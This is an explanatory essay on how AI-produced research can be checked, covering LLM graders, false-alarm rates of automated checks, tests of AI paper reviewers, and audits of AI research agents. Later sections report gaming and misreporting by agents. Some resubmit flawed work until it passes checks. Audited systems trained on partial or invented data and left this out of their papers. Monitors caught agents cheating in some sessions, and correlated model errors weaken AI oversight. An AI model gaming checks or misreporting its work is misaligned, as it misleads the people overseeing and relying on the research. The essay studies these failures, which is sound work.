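Grading by another model is faster, but the grader needs testing too. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes the usual method, which is to measure how often the grader agrees with people:

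agreement = outputs on which the model and people give the same verdict ÷ all outputs

Agreement with human labels, like accuracy, is a poor guide when errors are rare, because a grader that approves everything can still score highly. Precision and recall would reveal the problem, but they also require human labels. A grading model can therefore extend a small set of human judgements to many more outputs, but it can't replace them. The survey warns that researchers do too little testing against human labels when they use models to label large datasets.

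Nahar and colleagues cite research showing that a grader may also give a high score to text it would have been likely to write itself. They found teams using graders to check whether generated code had valid syntax, which an ordinary program can determine with certainty. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that an ordinary grader can use only the material it receives. It can't check a customer's account, for example, to confirm a refund mentioned in a summary. Some newer graders can search for evidence, but the paper compared five of them on three benchmarks and found uneven gains.

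People and models make different mistakes, so combining them can help. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compares three ways of deciding whether an agent completed its task, judging them against separately reviewed human labels. For one agent, the published percentages fit a sample of 78 tasks, 26 of them complete and 52 incomplete. The table shows counts calculated from those percentages and totals.

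| Reviewer | Failed tasks caught, of 52 | Completed tasks wrongly failed, of 26 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 45 | 12 | 75.6% |
| People alone | 34 | 7 | 67.9% |
| Both together | 44 | 6 | 82.1% |

The combination was the most accurate. It caught no more failures than the model alone, but it wrongly failed half as many completed tasks. The paper cautions that it has no significance tests, and by these counts the combination judged only five more tasks correctly than the model did. Since the standard was also human judgement, the comparison would miss any mistake that all the reviewers shared.

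### Changed inputs and older versions

Metamorphic tests, which are rare in public code, don't need a grader. *Zeno* (Cabrera, Fu and colleagues, 2023) mentions a tool that swaps the names in a text and checks whether a language model's output changes. The streaming company could replace "Anna" with "Maria" in a complaint and require the same summary apart from the name. But the test would still pass if the model left out the customer's refund request both times. A churn model that gave everyone a score of 0.3 would also pass a test that changes the account number.

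These tests can also fail when nothing is wrong, since a language model may word its summary differently on a second run. Some of the engineers Parnin and colleagues interviewed therefore tested structure more than content, for example by checking whether the model had cut off its code partway through. The paper calls this metamorphic testing, but a check for cut-off code needs only one output and no changed input. The check would also pass complete code that does the wrong thing.

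The last substitute is an earlier version of the same system. Where two versions give different answers, the team can look at those cases or let a trial decide. But as models improve, they disagree less often. For two models that each answer yes or no:

difference between their error rates ≤ share of cases where they disagree ≤ sum of their error rates

In an example from Mavridis and colleagues, one model is right 80% of the time and its successor 90%. If the new model corrects every old mistake and makes entirely new ones, the two disagree in 30% of cases, which is the maximum. If it makes only mistakes that the old model also made, they disagree in 10%. At Booking.com, only customers whom the two models would treat differently enter the trial, so a small improvement can be very hard to detect. The comparison also gives no information about mistakes that both models make.

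An old version is also a poor standard because some of its answers were wrong or were only one of several good ones. Cabrera and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, ten of whom built special test sets to check for particular failures. One said their team's set grew so large that they found it very hard to make progress if they allowed fewer than five failures. Results from earlier versions were also often scattered across tools or lost, which left teams with nothing to compare.

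Teams that rent a model may not control when it changes. One team in that study used Google's speech-recognition service until it stopped transcribing filler words such as "um". The change was probably an improvement for most users, but the team's product needed those words, so it had to switch services. In Nahar and colleagues' survey, 40.4% reported trouble with moving to a new model, and one manager said that each move meant going through everything again. Pan and colleagues found a team that kept old models running alongside new ones because its agent's prompts and tests depended on how the old model behaved, and an upgrade could break the agent.

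## What these reasons predict for checking AI-produced research

False alarms, upkeep and a lack of known right answers put product teams off testing, and they may also put people off checking AI-produced research. None of the product studies observed anyone checking such research, so the three predictions below are inferences from product testing.

Suppose the streaming company asks an AI agent whether a new training method helps its churn model find more leavers. The agent writes the code, runs the experiment and concludes that the new method raises recall from 60% to 66%. In the calculations below, a result is one such experiment and its conclusion. A result is flawed if its conclusion doesn't hold, and a flag marks a result as possibly flawed.

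### How much research AI systems do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, AI agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than the staff worked.

The company published newer figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. They finished an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so better agents may explain only part of the increase.

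Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, points out that in OpenAI's charts the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off while agent use has risen sharply. An agent can spend hours fixing code or repeating one experiment, so the number of results that need checking has probably grown much more slowly than agents' running time.

Evidence from other scientists suggests that testing is becoming the slow step. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% of them said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who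 saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking AI outputs, which is more than an hour and three quarters a week for someone who saves seven hours.

Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Much of their backlog also has little to do with reviewing AI's work. Gamble (2026) explains in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that checking a model's prediction in the physical sciences means running the experiment. The survey didn't assess the quality of the waiting hypotheses, although Codreanu told Gamble that many seem worth considering.

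*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed messages from 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT and found that the academics asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of requests. The other two thirds of answers didn't necessarily go unchecked, since a scientist can check an answer without telling ChatGPT. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

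### Reviewers will stop reading flags that are mostly false

Meta's engineers silenced an alert that was too often wrong. If reviewers of AI-produced research behave the same way, they will stop reading flags when most are false.

Suppose a laboratory runs 20 automatic checks on each of 10,000 results, of which 10% are flawed. Together the checks catch 90% of the flawed results. Each check also wrongly flags 2% of sound results, independently of the others.

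chance that at least one check flags a sound result = 1 − 0.98^20 = 33%

The checks therefore flag about 2,990 of the 9,000 sound results, along with 900 flawed ones, so only 23% of the roughly 3,900 flags mark real flaws. At half an hour each, reading them takes about 1,950 hours, which is roughly a year's work for one person and more than two hours for every flaw found.

The table gives the same calculation for other rates, always with 10,000 results and a recall of 90%.

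| Results that are flawed | Sound results each check wrongly flags | Flagged results | Flags that are real | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3,440 | 5% | 1,720 |
| 10% | 2% | 3,890 | 23% | 1,950 |
| 30% | 2% | 5,030 | 54% | 2,510 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 560 | 32% | 280 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 1,250 | 72% | 630 |
| 30% | 0.2% | 2,970 | 91% | 1,490 |

With a 2% false-alarm rate per check, most flags are correct only if more than about 27% of results are flawed. If AI systems get better at research and the checks stay the same, a growing share of flags will be false, and reviewers may lose patience with them.

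Whether the checks err independently also makes a large difference. If all 20 checks wrongly flagged the same 2% of sound results, there would be only 180 false flags, and 83% of flags would be real. Actual checks would probably fall between this case and full independence.

AI checkers have done better than 23% in tests on scientific papers. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), people confirmed 83% of one checker's flags. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), fewer than 10% of flags on clean papers were clearly false for most systems. Neither figure can replace the 2% in the calculation, because both are shares of flags and the 2% is the rate at which a single check flags sound results.

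Suppose 100 researchers run agents at OpenAI's October rate and each result takes ten hours of agent time, an invented figure. They would produce 10,000 results in about 22 working days. Reading every flag would take 11 full-time reviewers at the 2% rate and fewer than four at 0.2%.

Shankar and colleagues already found some evidence against the prediction, because the experienced engineers they interviewed preferred looking through alerts to muting them. A laboratory could test its own reviewers by adding results with known flaws to the flagged pile, since it couldn't tell from a log of opened flags whether anyone had read them properly. If most flags were false and reviewers still caught as many of the planted flaws after six months as in their first week, the prediction would be wrong.

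### Few checks will fit only one experiment

The data check in the earlier example needed six months to save as much time as it took to write. Many experiments run only once, so checks tailored to a single experiment will probably be rare in AI-produced research.

In the churn experiment, a tailored check might confirm that the test records leave out subscribers who received a discount that month, since the discount may be why they stayed. A more general check, that no subscriber appears in both the training and test records, would work for thousands of experiments.

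Suppose the tailored check takes four hours to write and has a 5% chance of finding a flaw. If finding one prevents 40 hours of work based on a wrong conclusion, the check saves two hours on average, which is less than the time spent writing it. A general check might take 40 hours to write and find a flaw in only 1% of experiments. But if the laboratory uses it on 1,000 experiments, the writing time is 2.4 minutes per experiment, and the check saves an average of 24 minutes on each.

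The product studies offer only indirect support. In public code, tests of cases specific to a project's subject were much rarer than smoke tests, but many of those projects were libraries, whose developers can't know what each user will study.

Someone could test this prediction by randomly sampling AI-produced experiments and looking in each for a check of an assumption specific to that experiment. To confirm that the check works, the tester would break the assumption and see whether the check fails. If more than, say, a quarter of the experiments had a working check of this kind, it would be hard to call such checks rare.

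### Checks will cover the code more than the conclusion

When product teams have no reliable way to tell whether an output is correct (a "test oracle"), they often test whatever has a definite answer. By analogy, checks on AI-produced research will confirm that the code ran and the numbers match more often than they confirm that the conclusion follows from those numbers.

A program can easily confirm that the 66% in the agent's report matches the 66% in its log. Establishing that the new training method caused the improvement is harder. Suppose the test records contain 400 leavers, and the agent tried 50 settings of the new method but only one of the old. If every setting had a true recall of 60%, chance alone would put most measurements between 55% and 65%. If the settings' errors were independent, the best of the 50 would score about 65.5% on average. The agent could then report a gain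 of about six points that doesn't exist, even though every number in its report matched its log.

OpenAI had to limit its measurements in a similar way for its September report. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and included only tasks for which it could find a known outcome. The success rates therefore provide little evidence about work whose outcome remains uncertain.

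OpenAI's staff also describe agents as better at fixing code than at judging research. They told the company that agents excel at solving problems with its research infrastructure, and one team stopped holding help sessions for researchers because fewer people came. But interviewees in the November report criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. If this difference lasts, checking that code runs will become easy sooner than checking conclusions.

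Mathematics is an exception because a proof-checking program can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions. OpenAI has released computer-checkable versions of many of its AI-generated proofs. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Hall reports that Codreanu contrasts such proofs with predictions about proteins, which a laboratory has to test in a living system.

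The prediction would therefore be wrong if, outside formal mathematics, as many results had their conclusions checked as had their code or numbers checked. Rerunning the churn experiment with equal tuning for both methods would count as checking its conclusion. The comparison should count results rather than checks, because an agent can easily add 50 trivial tests to one experiment.

### Cheap checks and patient reviewers

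AI systems can write and maintain checks in much less time than people can, which mainly casts doubt on the second prediction. If an agent writes the tailored check for the churn experiment in five minutes, the check is worth having as long as a person can confirm in less than about two hours that it tests the right thing. Agents already do similar maintenance. The Rundown AI cites Anthropic's account of its model Claude diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken data pipeline, then asking an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

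An AI system also doesn't start ignoring alerts after seeing too many, so it could read all 3,900 flags and send reviewers only the ones that seem real. If it correctly dismissed 90% of the false flags and wrongly dismissed 5% of the real ones, reviewers would receive about 1,150 flags, of which 74% were real. Their reading time would fall from 1,950 hours to fewer than 600, but they would no longer see 45 of the real flaws. The first prediction might then never apply, because most of the flags that reached people would be real.

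Checking research is also often less urgent than responding to problems in a live service. An engineer on call may have minutes to respond to an alert, but a laboratory can still check the churn experiment next month. The laboratory could first read a random 100 of the 3,900 flags, which would take 50 hours, to find out which checks cause the most false flags. It could then repair those checks and run them again on all 10,000 stored results. If this reduced the false-flag rate to 0.2% per check without causing the checks to miss more flaws, reading the remaining flags would take about 630 hours.

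Waiting helps only if reviewers eventually catch up. At the 2% rate, 100 researchers producing results as fast as assumed above would generate about 177 flags each working day. Five full-time reviewers could read 80 of them, so the backlog would grow by almost 100 a day.

Other researchers may also build on a result before anyone has checked it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, The Rundown AI reports. One mistake can therefore affect several papers, and it can affect more if checking is delayed.

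### When an AI system can adapt to the checks

An AI doing research can change its work until the work passes a check, unlike the streaming company's subscriber table, which doesn't change in response to a data check. If developers train the AI to pass certain checks, or tell it to keep trying until it does, it may pass them without reaching a correct conclusion.

This can happen without any intent to deceive. The checks in the calculation miss 10% of flawed results. Suppose an agent responds to each flag by changing a few settings and resubmitting, and each new version is still flawed but has an independent 10% chance of passing. Within ten attempts, the agent would get a flawed result through about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). The laboratory would see only a result that passed all 20 checks, unless it kept a record of the failed attempts.

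A checker may also share the author's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, which could explain part of this agreement.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. Checking with a newer, better model could therefore catch more errors overall while making the remaining ones harder to find.

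Suppose the first set of checks misses 100 of the 1,000 flawed results. A second checker that also misses 10%, independently of the first, would leave only ten undetected. If it instead missed 80% of those 100, 80 would remain. The same problem affects an AI system that sorts flags. If the system tended to accept the author's mistakes, it might dismiss 40% of the real flags instead of 5%, and reviewers would then see only 540 of the 1,000 flawed results. Most of the flags they read would still be real, so they would have little reason to suspect a problem.

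Choosing a different kind of checker may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster graders. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they put more effort into grading. But an error here means a disagreement with human graders, and according to the paper, some of these may come from unstated grading conventions or from disagreement among the humans.

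## Evidence from tests of checking AI-produced research

Most tests of AI checkers use papers written by people. Researchers plant errors in papers, or choose papers with known errors, and count how many the checker finds. AI-produced research may contain other kinds of error, and an audit of two AI research systems found some that would be hard to detect from the paper alone.

### Flags that are right but trivial

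*To Err Is Human* used the language model GPT-5 to look for errors in 2,500 published machine learning papers. One call to the model listed possible errors in a paper, and a second call rechecked each one and removed those that seemed false. This checker flagged at least one error in 99.2% of the papers, with an average of 4.7 per paper. The researchers checked 316 flags in 60 papers themselves and confirmed 263 (83%).

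Most of the confirmed errors were minor, such as a wrong cross-reference or a typo in a formula. The researchers considered 86 of them substantive, meaning that they could change a result or confuse a typical reader. For a laboratory that acts only on substantive errors, 27% of the 316 flags would be useful. The figure would probably be lower for a random set of papers, because the researchers chose papers in which the checker had marked at least one flag as substantive. It did this for about a quarter of the 2,500 papers.

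A laboratory could save a lot of reading by looking only at the flags that the checker marks as substantive, but it would miss 24 of the 86 errors that the researchers considered substantive. The checker marked 76 of the confirmed errors as substantive, and the researchers agreed about 62 of those.

The study is therefore evidence against the prediction that most flags will be false. But reviewers could also tire of flags that are correct but unimportant. Engineers at Meta silenced alerts that had correctly reported missing values.

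When errors are rarer, a much larger share of flags is false. *PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a tool that looks for factual errors in peer reviews, such as a complaint that a paper lacks a summary when it has one. In a set of reviews of language-processing papers, 4.8% of the comments contained such an error. In a simulation, the tool flagged the most suspicious 5% of comments, and its flags hit an error two to three times as often as random flags would. Out of 1,000 comments, it would flag 50, and five to seven of those flags would be correct, so roughly 86% to 90% would be false. This supports the prediction's arithmetic, but a simulation can't show whether people would stop reading.

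Precision is hard to measure on real papers because a checker can find an error that nobody knew about. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tests models on 83 papers with 91 known errors and counts every other flag as false, which makes precision look worse than it is. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) uses language models as judges and acknowledges that it has no gold standard for precision. Human experts also have to use judgement. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an expert responded to one AI comment by pointing out that the study may have aimed to get closer to a certain accuracy, not to beat it, so a comment like that can be right about the numbers and still misunderstand the study's goal.

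*Auditing AI peer reviewers* used language models and computer programs to judge the flags that twelve systems raised on unaltered papers. The researchers had built one of the twelve systems, Skepthical, and used its mathematics module to judge every system's mathematics flags. Those flags were the main source of false positives, so a fault in the module could affect the most important part of the comparison.

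People may tolerate a checker's false flags if its correct ones are valuable enough. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler et al., 2026) describes a checker that Google offered to authors before the submission deadlines of two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. It reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, but in a survey afterwards, only 56% of 124 STOC authors and 65% of 733 ICML authors said its feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Yet more than 90% of each group found it mostly or very helpful, and more than 90% would use it again. About 12% of the STOC authors and 35% of the ICML authors said it had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix.

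This is the best evidence here against the prediction that people will ignore unreliable flags. However, these authors were reading one report about their own paper just before a deadline, while an engineer on call gets alerts about other people's data for years. The survey also received fewer than one response for every five submissions, and authors who disliked the tool may not have replied.

### What the checkers miss

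A checker could avoid false alarms by flagging almost nothing, so its recall also matters. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) measured recall by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The table compares this test with the three others that report how many known errors a checker found.

| Test | Papers and known errors | Who decided whether the checker had found an error | Recall | Precision |
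|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To Err Is Human* | 15 altered copies of five machine learning papers, 90 planted errors | The researchers | 60% | 83%, on 60 other papers |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers* | 30 preprints in astrophysics and machine learning, 357 planted errors | A panel of three language models | Best system: 71% in astrophysics, 81% in machine learning | False-positive rate under 10% for most systems |
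| Litvak | Ten psychology papers, 100 planted errors | A language model, with spot checks | 30% to 71%; 93% for all systems combined | Not measured |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 26 mathematics and computer science papers, 29 real errors | A language model, with a researcher auditing each grade | 55% for one model call, 90% for the full tool | Not reported |

Jayaram and colleagues tested their tool on papers with real errors that had led to corrections or retractions. The tool divides a paper into sections, uses more computing on the difficult ones and combines the results. Every paper had an error, so the test can't show how often the tool would raise false alarms on sound papers. The retractions are public, so some of them could have been in a model's training data.

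Jayaram and colleagues explain why running a model more times is a poor way to raise recall. Suppose each run lists ten possible problems, with a 10% chance that one of them is a critical error. After ten runs, a person would have to read about 100 possible problems to find, on average, one critical error.

Recall also depends heavily on the model. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested three leading models, using the same one-sentence request for a referee report on each astrophysics paper. GPT-5.5 found 61% of the planted errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Two smaller open models designed for reviewing papers found less than 3% in either field. A laboratory that installed one of these without testing it would have almost no check on errors.

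The same study also gave Claude Opus 4.7 identical instructions with and without Claude Code, a program that lets the model run code and look up papers. On the astrophysics papers, the tools raised its recall from 79% to 91% for errors in numbers and from 55% to 71% for errors in mathematics. For general errors, which include contradictions between a paper's methods and its results, recall went from 58% to 56%. These figures are rough because there were only about 45 errors of each type, but they fit the prediction that checks will cover calculations better than conclusions.

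Omissions were the hardest errors to find in Litvak's test. Seven of the 100 planted errors got past every system, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the information about preregistration (a public plan made before a study starts) and the statement that the paper reported all measures and exclusions, and no system noted the omission. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that the researchers measured many things and reported only those that worked.

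Litvak's results also suggest that different checkers tend to miss the same errors. Combining all the systems raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93, so a second checker can help a lot. But all eleven systems on the leaderboard missed the same seven errors in 100, and if they missed errors independently, this would happen with only about one error in 6,500. Several of the eleven are versions of the same model, and some errors are harder to find than others. Whichever explains the shared misses, adding more checkers of this kind would not have found the missing statements.

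### The paper alone, or the code and logs too

AI systems that carry out research can leave out important information as well. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) audited two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can run experiments and write a paper about them. They invented a puzzle so that the systems couldn't have seen the answers in training. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule decides which strings count as correct. For example, the rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

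In one experiment, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data at random. Even a model that had learned the rule perfectly should then score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had used only part of the data or made up new data, rather than training on the test answers, and it sometimes left this out of its papers. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper.

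Luo and colleagues could recognize the impossible scores because they had set the limit themselves. Readers of ordinary papers rarely know the best possible score. If an agent told the streaming company that its new churn model had a recall of 66%, the company couldn't tell from that number that the agent had tested the model on a tenth of the subscribers.

The researchers also tested how the systems choose which results to take forward, by having each system pick the best of five finished experiments. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choice both times.

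| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems let test scores influence their choice. The same flaw appears in the churn example, where an agent tries 50 settings and reports the best one. If a paper describes only the winning experiment, readers can't tell how much of its score is luck.

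Other choices were arbitrary. When Agent Laboratory had to pick four of 20 datasets, it took the first four listed in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across difficulty levels, but when the researchers showed it the best existing score for each dataset, it took 47% of its choices from the easiest fifth.

Luo and colleagues also had a language model look for these kinds of flaws. Its verdicts were right 51% of the time, about chance, when it was given only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it was also given the logs and code. The researchers recommend that journals require both for AI-produced papers. A company that runs its own agents is in a better position than a journal because it can keep every log from the start.

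Even 74% accuracy would leave reviewers with many false flags. Suppose the auditor is right about 74% of flawed papers and 74% of sound ones. Then only 24% of its flags will be real if 10% of papers are flawed, and 55% if 30% are. The audit doesn't establish how common flaws are in AI-produced research generally, and other evidence gives only a hint. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

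The audit supports the prediction that conclusions will be harder to check than code and numbers. The audit covers only two systems, both running on models from 2025, and newer agents may make fewer of these mistakes. But a better model reading only the paper couldn't see an experiment the paper leaves out.

### Keeping the checkers working

An AI checker can be cheap to run, but assessing its comments takes a reviewer's time. GPT-5.5, the best system in Litvak's test, cost about 30 cents per paper, while the commercial service Refine.ink cost about $50. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers. If each takes two minutes to assess, a reviewer needs about an hour and 40 minutes per paper.

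None of these tests measures how often AI-written checks need repair, so they don't show whether upkeep will make tailored checks rare. They do include some examples of repairs. Litvak used an AI agent to help build the test, and the agent's first methods for matching comments to planted errors were too simple. The first set of planted errors was also too easy, so Litvak wrote harder ones. Publishing those errors makes them less useful for future tests, because new models may train on them.

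Some of the upkeep comes from changes to the models. Google's tool got dates wrong and relied on outdated knowledge, which Jayaram and colleagues say they fixed with better search. Luo and colleagues had to replace the model that wrote code for The AI Scientist v2 because the original was no longer available. Litvak notes that providers can update a model without changing its name, and that the two commercial reviewing services give no version number. A laboratory that measured its checker's recall in June therefore can't assume the figure still holds in December without repeating the test, preferably with new planted errors.

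These checkers are general, so a laboratory can use them on many papers. This fits the prediction that few checks will suit only one experiment, but the support is weak because researchers who compare checkers across many papers have to choose general ones. A fair test would look at how laboratories check their own AI-produced experiments.

### Proofs, scores and expert opinion

A laboratory can automate more of its checks if it has a right answer to compare results with. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean comes close to a complete test oracle, so people can trust the steps of a proof without reading them.

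A person still has to read the theorem. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof, because no even prime is greater than 2. If an AI system accidentally added an impossible condition to a theorem, the proof checker would accept the proof, even though the theorem would apply to nothing. A formal definition can also differ from what mathematicians mean by the same word. If checking a theorem's statement and definitions takes ten minutes, checking 10,000 theorems would take almost 1,700 hours.

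Experiments on AI models have no such proof, but some have a score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten kinds of unwanted behaviour to reduce in small language models, such as deception, flattery and revealing private information. Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks. The agents proposed training methods, and a separate program scored the trained models with this formula:

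share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If a method raises a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 90%, it has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The program combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero. The program also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

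The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for flattery to 96% for exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. Most behaviours had roughly 150 to 200 attempts, so the top score was probably partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore also used a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the leading method beat the untrained model on it for all ten behaviours. Because they also used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, they kept a further test, a series of simulated conversations, out of that choice.

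The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents had an advantage, because they could revise their methods after seeing scores and the researchers could not. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as a reason for people to choose the benchmarks and agents to search for methods.

Every method got a score, so this study is a counterexample to the prediction that conclusions will get less checking than code. The researchers also checked the code, using one AI monitor to confirm that each method followed the rules and another to compare the code with a short paper the agent had to write before seeing any results. They found and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent sessions. They used the same monitors for all ten behaviours, which fits the prediction about general checks. The more demanding tests, such as the simulated conversations,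 covered only the selected methods. All of this depended on people having already built good benchmarks for the behaviours.

There is no comparable score for choosing which research to do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used experts' preferences as the standard instead. An AI system wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four reading each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

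The researchers often disagreed about which of two proposals they preferred. Before the discussions, their preferences matched 53% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. Afterwards, they matched 49% of the time overall and 68% of the time for judgements that a researcher was very confident about. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experts would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time.

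The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the chosen answer in 60% of the 92 pairs. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so this is barely better than chance. The other models scored within that range.

The 77% applies to pairs chosen because an expert had a strong preference. For an ordinary pair of proposals, the experts' answers were close to random, so there is no agreed answer for a model to match. Agreement also doesn't show that the experts were right, because the test didn't include carrying out the proposals to see which worked. Baig and colleagues found that 23% of disagreements in the discussions came from different expectations about how AI systems would behave, and 17% from someone misreading the proposal. More careful reading could prevent the misreadings, but settling the different expectations would require experiments.

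The experts and the models may both have had too little time. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and suggested that the models also did too little reasoning. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more effort. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. On 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question, hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs.
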